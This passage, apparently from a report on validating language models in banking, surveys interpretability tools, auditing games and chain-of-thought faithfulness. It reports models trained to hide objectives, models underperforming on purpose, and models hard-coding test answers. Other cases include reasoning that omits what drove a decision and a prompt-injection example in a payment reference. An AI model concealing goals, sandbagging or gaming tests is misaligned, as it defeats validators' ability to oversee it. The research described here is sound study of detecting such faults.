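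Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Validators look for weaknesses in a regression's equation in much the same way. But each of the three circuits the team studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

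Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tested the removal method on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. In another test, many circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually got right. Drori attributes these problems to the removal method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

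Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single weights inside the full model. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, had a language model write a rule describing those places, and checked the rule on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that held up, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore made many more weights interpretable, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description.

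Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to produce readable frontier models, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

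Limiting activations instead of weights may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in each feed-forward step to be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 units and used it to predict when the unit would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. Within the range they tested, tightening the limit from 64 active units to eight required only about 2.3 times as many units to keep the same performance. Nobody knows yet whether these results hold for a model that can read a loan file.

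Banks will mostly use dense models that already exist. For such models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type and used the bridges to carry that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. The dense model had four layers. A validator who relied on such a sparse model would also need evidence that it computes its answers the same way as the bank's dense model.

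## Reading the internal activity of large language models

Banks mostly use language models that somebody else trained in the ordinary way, so a validator who wants meaningful intermediate results has to recover them from the activations. Researchers have built several tools that give a person something to read, such as a score, a label, a diagram or a few lines of English, but the reading may be wrong. The best check is to change the activations, let the model finish its calculation and see whether the output changes as it should if the reading is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a test does not rely on the explanation it is testing. Analysts do something similar when they feed a trading desk's prices into a value-at-risk engine to find which part is at fault.

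### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one that detects missed payments in loan files, a validator would:

1. Collect a few thousand files and label each one according to whether it reports a missed payment.
2. Run the language model on every file and save the activations from one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those activations.
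4. Test the regression on new files, preferably from a different source.

The result has the same form as the default regression but takes activations as inputs. A person reads one number, the estimated probability that the property is present.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful user requests, using 4,046 requests to a model with nine billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect when tested on 3,850 requests from other sources, some of them disguised with tricks that the training examples did not contain. The team first had to remove formatting differences between the collections of harmful and harmless requests, because a probe could have learned to spot closing brackets instead of harm.

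Concepts that share activations can also cause errors in a probe. In the earlier example of five facts stored in two activations, a probe might report a missed payment whenever activation 1 exceeds 0.7. If a missed payment were the only fact present for a borrower, activation 1 would be 1.00 and the probe would detect it. If the borrower had also recently divorced, activation 1 would be 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the probe would fail to detect the missed payment. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so the interference is usually smaller.

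Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe correctly predicts an applicant's sex from the activations for a loan file that never states it. The model may have inferred sex from a first name without this affecting the risk rating. To test whether it did, the validator can subtract the probe's pattern from the activations and let the model finish. If the rating changes, information about sex probably affected it, though the pattern may also carry something correlated with sex, such as occupation.

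### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained on another model's activations, produces its own list of candidate concepts. It rewrites a list of activations h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training reduces the gap between the two sides and penalises the use of many features at once, so almost every a is zero for any given text.

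A person or another language model then reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and gives the feature a label. If those texts are arrears notices and reminders about late instalments, the label might be "missed payments". Researchers test a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. They test what the feature does by raising or lowering its strength and running the rest of the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the training rewards readable features, and that a label can accurately predict where a feature is active while describing only something correlated with what the feature does.

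The penalty on active features can cause a wrong reading. In the five-fact example, a self-employed borrower with flood damage has activations of 0.62 and 0. The correct description uses two features at full strength. But 0.62 times the missed-payments pattern fits these activations equally well with only one feature, so the penalty would favor it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A close reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

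The Google DeepMind team used its harmful-request test to check whether autoencoders were useful in practice. A classifier based on a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features did well on requests similar to those examples, but clearly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed about half the gap. Probes also did worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

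Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders in response, partly because other groups had reported similar disappointing results. They did not call the tools useless, since an autoencoder had revealed the stray formatting in their data. They also could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it.

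More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026) proposed doing without the autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. They chose neurons in open-weight models based on which texts activate each neuron and what it adds to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A validator with labeled loan files would therefore probably still get better results from an ordinary probe.

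### Tracing "Dallas" to "Austin"

Features are more useful to a validator if their connections are known too. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features combine to produce one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the results of the original model's feed-forward steps using features that are mostly inactive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features.
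2. For the prompt they want to study, they keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add error terms that cover whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The combination then gives exactly the original output.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. As in a regression, the contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by a weight.
4. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which still account for about 80% of the behavior.
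5. A person labels the remaining features and puts similar ones into groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's graph of the model's internal activity, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthen a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming group together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

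The researchers labeled and grouped the features before running their tests. They then changed the activations of the original model:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, the capital-naming features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The capital-naming features weaken and the "Texas" features hardly change |
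| Suppress the capital-naming features | The model supplies words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "Texas" group nearly meets the four conditions for a checkable intermediate result. It has a name, a reader can say which prompts should activate it, the graph shows its place in the calculation, and the swap with California tests it separately from the original answer.

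The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest transcoder on its own predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases. The error terms close that gap, but nobody can interpret them. Some of the agreement in intervention tests also follows automatically from how the researchers apply the change, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the change's effect on the model's output.

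The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what a model did with a passage about missed payments, but not why the model attended to that passage rather than another. With a long loan file, the validator may most want to know the reason for that selection.

### How often tracing works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the intervention tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the work takes a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. The researchers selected the published examples from their successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction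 of the model's mechanisms.

If every attempt took two hours, a validator who traced 100 short prompts would spend 200 hours to get about 25 usable explanations. A bank's prompts may be a hundred times longer. Each graph also explains only one token, so a 300-token credit memo would need 300 graphs.

Tracing a model's computation and finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model is sound. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a very significant chance their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. Suppose a validator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that tracing would reveal such a fault a quarter of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls only to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or 7.7%.

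### Translating activations into English

Labeling features and drawing graphs is slow, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes four or five short fragments of English. The second, the reconstructor, reads those fragments and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate.

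The measure of success is the share of variation recovered,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average list and E an average over many examples. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8, according to Šekrst and Geld, and each tool reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

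The most encouraging case for a validator is one in which researchers traced a strange output to a fault in Anthropic's training data, much as an analyst traces excess value-at-risk exceptions to a stale price series. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded to an English-speaking user as if the user were Russian. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model was representing the user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated that. The text led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses.

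The researchers also tested readings by editing them. When the model was about to write the second line of a couplet, the reading mentioned ending on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activations, not that the description is true. Suppose every file with a missed payment in the training text also mentions a collection agency. The reconstructor could then rebuild the activations from "collection agency" alone, even if the model's later layers used only the missed payment. Editing the description does not fully answer the objection, because the added difference carries the edited words, and the model may respond to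 them as it would to an instruction in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser can make things up and that their training does not directly reward faithful text, so they checked their main cases with other methods. In one case, the model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its own earlier answer. The verbaliser's text described this, and attribution graphs confirmed it.

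*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reconstructs the source text from the activations, then has a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. A reader can find errors in the reconstruction by comparing it with the original text. This helps with questions about facts in the input, such as a borrower's income, but not with questions about how the model reasoned, because there is no original record of the reasoning to compare with.

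A verbaliser may also derive its answers from the surrounding words rather than from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. Without retraining, the same verbaliser produced a different answer for each of three copies given identical text, so its answers must have drawn on the activations. This matters to banks that adapt a model to their own data, because training a new verbaliser for every copy would cost more than the audit.

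Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, give shorter readings. The lens uses the average effect of small changes in activations to estimate which words a model's intermediate layers represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably detects the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning, and have released the code.

### Looking for planted behaviors

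Examples such as Dallas and Austin show what a tool can do on cases that researchers choose. A harder test is to hide something in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lindsey and colleagues later found that features for those biases were active in every conversation with the model, even when the biases were irrelevant.

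The experiment showed that an audit can work, but four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped. Nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. Taylor and colleagues later ran a game with human teams in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A bank might worry about a similar problem, such as a research assistant that quietly favors one fund manager. The agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool at a time. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the researchers counted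 the run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

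The three best tools need no access to activations. The five tools that do need it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these five tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

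A tool can also find the right clue without the investigator recognizing it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, features related to AI regulation helped the agent find a model's bias against such regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 using chat alone. Generating many prompts exposed the bias in 15 of 16.

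These results may not hold for newer tools or better auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator, and say that further work on the tools could improve results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed those using other methods on an automated auditing benchmark, even without the training data. But hidden behaviors that researchers plant through brief additional training may be easier to find inside a model than faults that arise on their own.

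### A change of priorities at two developers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that, over the year to December 2025, the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic made a similar shift over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

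Developers are studying models' internal activity partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

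The UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and it includes financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents may work. A bank that hopes to validate a model by reading its activations is therefore relying on methods that their developers use only alongside other safeguards.

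### What a bank can use

None of the experiments described here involved a banking task, such as reviewing a loan file or credit memo. The results from probes that detect harmful requests and graphs of how a model answers questions about state capitals suggest which methods might work, but a bank would have to measure error rates on its own documents.

Access is the more immediate obstacle. Most banks send text to a vendor's interface and receive text back.

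| Method | What the validator needs |
|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labeled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and an autoencoder trained on that model |
| Attribution graph | Weights, a transcoder trained on that model and the ability to change activations |
| Activation-to-text tool | Activations and a verbaliser trained on that model or a close relative |
| Tests with generated prompts | The interface only, although some vendors do not accept raw text or partly written answers |

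A validator who can access a model only through an interface cannot use any of the first four methods. Testing an open-weight model instead would not help much, because that model's activations are not evidence about the vendor's model. The bank can ask whether the vendor monitors activations, how often its monitors miss problems or raise false alarms, and whether it confirmed its readings by changing the activations. The validator would still be relying on the vendor's own evidence, which it could not reproduce.

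A bank that runs an open-weight model has more options. Anthropic's 2025 release *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* lets anyone generate attribution graphs for popular open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained autoencoders for some of them. Probes are the most practical starting point because they need little compute and the bank can measure their errors on labeled files.

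Even a good probe is better at directing human review than at replacing it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan files contain a problem, and a probe detects 95% of the problem files while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag 95 problem files and 495 others, so about one flagged file in six has the problem. Reviewers would read 590 files instead of 10,000 and miss five of the 100 problem files.

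Internal tools could also help investigate a particular failure, such as the summarising tool omitting a customer's most serious complaint. An attribution graph is poorly suited to an omission because it explains a token that the model produced. A validator could instead train a probe to detect such complaints and apply it at the point where the model starts to write. If the probe detects the complaint, the information reached that point and the model left it out while writing. If not, the model may have lost the information while processing the transcript, or the probe may have failed. To rule out a failed probe, the validator would have to test it on transcripts that the tool summarised correctly.

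## Making AI systems write out their intermediate steps

A bank that uses a language model only through a vendor's interface cannot inspect the model's activations, but it can have the system write out intermediate steps in ordinary language. How much a reviewer can rely on those steps depends on how the system produces them.

In a chain of thought, a language model writes out reasoning steps before it answers. These steps may not reflect the calculation that produced the answer.

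In a prompt chain, designers split a task into fixed steps and send the model a separate prompt for each one. If the model has only the previous output to work from at each step, that output is a true intermediate result, and the bank can often test it against its own records.

An agent trace is a log of what an AI agent did. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Software records the actions and results, so the log can show that a search took place, but the agent's stated reason for the search is still chain of thought.

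### Hsu's case for actionability

In *AI Actionability Over Interpretability*, former Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu (2025) proposed that banks structure their use of AI models so that staff can fix what goes wrong, instead of trying to understand the models. When a value-at-risk model fails a back-test, staff can trace the failure to a component and fix it. In Hsu's view, conventional models are trustworthy because staff can do this.

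Nobody can yet take a language model apart in this way. Hsu cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a true "MRI for AI" was five years away. A bank's system also includes document search, filters and external tools, so understanding the language model alone would not explain every failure.

Hsu concludes that supervisors should ask banks for enough visibility to diagnose and repair a failure, and should make clear that banks need not explain the model's internal calculation. Demanding interpretability would frustrate banks and damage regulators' credibility. Hsu recommends providing this visibility through chains of thought, prompt chains and agent traces, and notes that people are also trying these techniques in medicine.

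### Tracing an error through ten prompts

Hsu's main example is a money-laundering investigation. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime, and investigators spend much of their time on false alarms. Instead of asking a model whether a transaction is suspicious, Hsu would send it ten prompts. Most of the outputs can be checked separately:

| Prompt | What it asks for | Possible check |
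|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work as an investigator under named rules and bank policies, and cite them | Read the prompt |
| 2 | A summary of the transaction in the bank's format | Payment records |
| 3 | True or false for each red flag, plus sanctions and press searches | Definitions of the flags, repeat searches |
| 4 | A risk score from 0 to 100, with the top five drivers and their weights | Scores of similar cases |
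| 5 | Linked customers and devices, and unusual patterns among them | The bank's database |
| 6 | Possible innocent and criminal explanations, ranked by likelihood | An investigator's judgment |
| 7 | Missing customer information that affects the decision | The customer's file |
| 8 | A narrative of one or two pages | Earlier outputs |
| 9 | A pass for the narrative, or a list of fixes | The bank's checklist |
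| 10 | A recommendation to file, not file or escalate, with reasons | The bank's thresholds |

Suppose a customer makes six cash deposits of $9,500 in one week. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up cash to avoid this is a crime called structuring. The chain nevertheless recommends no report. An investigator who knows the customer disagrees, and reads the outputs backwards:

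1. Prompt 10 produced "do not file" because the risk score was 20 and the bank's threshold is 60. The recommendation follows from the policy.
2. Prompt 4 produced a score of 20 because every red flag was false. That is reasonable too.
3. Prompt 3 marked structuring as false because the summary listed a single deposit of $57,000. The flag is right for that summary.
4. Prompt 2 produced the summary, and the payment records show six deposits. The model had added them together, so the error is here.

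To confirm the diagnosis, the investigator corrects the summary by hand and reruns the chain from prompt 3. If the chain now recommends a report, the bad summary was enough to cause the mistake. The compliance team can then rewrite prompt 2 to require a separate line for every transaction.

If the bank runs all ten prompts in one conversation, the model still has the original records when it answers prompt 3, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the flags came from the summary or the records. The weights that prompt 4 requests are also weaker evidence than they look. A model may write that the size of the deposits accounts for 40% of the score, but that figure is generated text, not a coefficient the software used to calculate the score.

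Hsu concedes that prompt chains can become brittle as they grow and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material the model reads. For example, a money launderer could write "mark all flags false" in a payment reference.

### The cost of ten steps

Splitting up a task creates more places for an error. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain. Ten steps that are each 98% reliable give

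0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

A bank that ran 10,000 alerts through such a chain would get about 1,800 results with an error somewhere. For the whole chain to be 98% reliable, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

If the errors are not independent, the share of clean results could be higher or slightly lower. It could range from 98%, if all the errors fell on the same difficult 2% of alerts, down to 80%, if no alert had more than one error.

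Models may also make errors more often at later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these stayed correct through the fifteenth turn in fewer than half of its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoided this effect. One of them, a version of GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

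*LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long tasks are concentrated on a few hard steps. A chain with nine steps at 99.9% reliability and one at 83% is also 82% reliable overall, but a person who checked and corrected only the hard step would raise that to 99%. A bank can also use ordinary software instead of the language model for some steps, such as searching a sanctions list or comparing a score with a threshold. If code that never failed handled four of the ten steps and the model handled the other six at 98% reliability, the chain would be 89% reliable.

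A single prompt may be even less reliable than 82%, so that figure alone doesn't justify using one. *LEAD* finds that long tasks must be split up for performance to be stable. The bank has to measure the single prompt and the split version on the same alerts.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Chains of thought take much less work to set up than prompt chains, since nobody has to design the steps. But a reviewer can use one to find a fault only if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and commonly test it by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed the model's choice.

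*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Such figures are approximate, because three ways of grading the same responses have given rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

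Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A bank that gets only the final answers from its vendor would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in lending decisions. The researchers gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one respect. With Claude Sonnet 4, changing a sentence about the applicant's religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favor of minority religions. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one application and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A validator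 who read the reasoning for only one of the applications would have found it sensible.

### Whether the written steps affect the answer

A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer and still contain steps that affect the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed, using 16 models on up to six tasks. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of the tasks. For GPT-5.4, it changed the answer 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

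Written reasoning may be useful even if deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer, because several sentences may contain the same information. Kimi K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. A reviewer still could not identify any one sentence as the cause of an answer. Asking for better explanations hardly helps. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of deletions that changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

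In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They did this more than 21,000 times with the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error explains little of the difference. When they altered a number in a hard arithmetic task, as they had in the school mathematics, the model got the answer wrong in 64.5% of cases.

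In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models. They could decode the models' final answers from activations well before the answers appeared in the text, especially on easy questions. Jia and Mu see this pattern as a problem for anyone monitoring a model while it works, because the text has little effect on the answer on easy tasks, and on hard ones an error may reach the answer before anyone can step in. The pattern is better for Hsu's purpose, since a reviewer investigates after the event and hard cases probably account for many of the failures.

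The reviewer must also recognize which step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by having a model finish the same solution 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it. In one geometry solution, two sentences each began a check for mistakes. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

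Du and colleagues then trained other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Among the 0.5% of steps these models rated highest, 55% to 60% were actually important when the solution was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. Reviewers mostly investigate wrong answers, so this too favors Hsu. But part of the success may be trivial, because in many wrong solutions the decisive step was the one that stated the answer.

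Some newer models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems in general may become harder to audit and investigate.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

An agent's log can run to hundreds of entries, and a mistake may come long before its effect is visible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film in tenth place, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The paper's method uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and it correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

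On 184 failed runs that people had annotated, the best version of the method found the exact step 52.7% of the time and came within three steps 71.7% of the time. On 300 runs from a second collection, in which researchers had inserted the errors, it found the exact step 80.3% of the time.

Some failures have no single faulty step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from the first collection and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and a second carried it out badly.

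Ma and colleagues therefore judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it helps. Their software edits the suspected instruction or plan, keeps everything before it and reruns the rest. These reruns turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. Most failures on the general tasks remained even with a full log, so by Hsu's standard these agents were only partly actionable. The edits could not give an agent an ability it lacked, such as searching within a web page.

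### Repairs that only seem to work

Because a language model's outputs vary from run to run, a failure may disappear after a repair that did nothing. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Repair or Resample?*, using 536 failed runs of web tasks. When they reran a task with the model's randomness set to zero, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. Yet restarting the task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, solved at most 6.9% of the tasks within three attempts. A bank that counted the disappearance of the original failure as a repair would often miss a new failure.

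Luan and colleagues did better by replaying the recorded steps up to the suspicious one and intervening there. A single intervention of this kind solved 20.15% of the tasks. Replay also makes the comparison fairer, because the steps before the intervention stay the same.

A change to a prompt that fixes one case may cause errors in others. Nobody can calculate in advance how a new sentence in prompt 2 will affect next month's summaries. Listing every transaction separately would fix the six merged deposits, but for a shop with 4,000 card payments, it might make the summary so long that the model misses a red flag at prompt 3.

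Hsu's defenders can answer that a bank should test a repair on more than the case that prompted it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can work. The model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating agent suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30. The agent then found that "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. The researchers do not treat the resulting explanations as established, because many probably miss part of the cause.

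### Failures that nobody reports

Hsu's approach begins when somebody notices a failure. A bank can see a loss larger than value-at-risk in its own accounts, but nobody tells it about the money launderer it missed. In the example of the six deposits, the bank would have closed the alert if the investigator had not happened to know the customer, and prompt 2 could have gone on merging deposits in other cases. The effect of religion on loan approvals also could not be seen in single files, and Arcuschin and colleagues found it only by comparing pairs.

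One reply is that conventional models also fail unnoticed, and that prompt chains make failures easier to look for. A reviewer can compare 300 summaries with payment records without repeating 300 investigations. If 1% of summaries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. This works for steps whose output can be checked against the bank's records, but less well for prompt 6, because experienced investigators may rank the possible explanations differently.

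Tracing failures is also hard to fit into model risk management, because validators normally review a model before the bank relies on it, when there may be no failures to trace. Validators could insert errors themselves. For example, they could corrupt one output in each of 100 test chains, then record how often reviewers find the right step and how often their repair works on new cases. This would measure actionability directly, but the result might be too optimistic. Deng and colleagues' method did much better on the collection with inserted errors than on the other one, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

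## Testing outputs in place of checking the working

Before a bank relies on a model, validators can run it on many cases and judge the results. For the regression that predicts defaults, this takes little more than record-keeping, because every forecast can eventually be compared with an outcome. Sudjianto and Zhang say validators should also look for weak spots in a predictive model, assess how reliable its outputs are and test how noise in its inputs affects it. All of these checks require outputs that a computer can score.

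When a tool summarises a complaint call, no later event shows whether the summary was right. Two good summaries of the same call may have hardly a sentence in common, and the tool may write a different one if somebody runs it again.

### Five reviews of a model's outputs

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose six reviews of conceptual soundness mostly concern how a bank set up such a tool, propose five more for what it writes:

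| Review | What validators do with the summarising tool |
|---|---|
| Performance and replication | Grade summaries for completeness, accuracy and fluency, and check whether a second run gives the same result |
| Robustness | Put synonyms or misspellings into a transcript and check that the summary keeps its meaning |
| Weakness detection | Group the calls by subject or style and look for groups with poor summaries |
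| Hallucination | Look for plausible statements that are false or that the transcript does not support |
| Toxicity | Run a classifier for offensive language over a large set of summaries |

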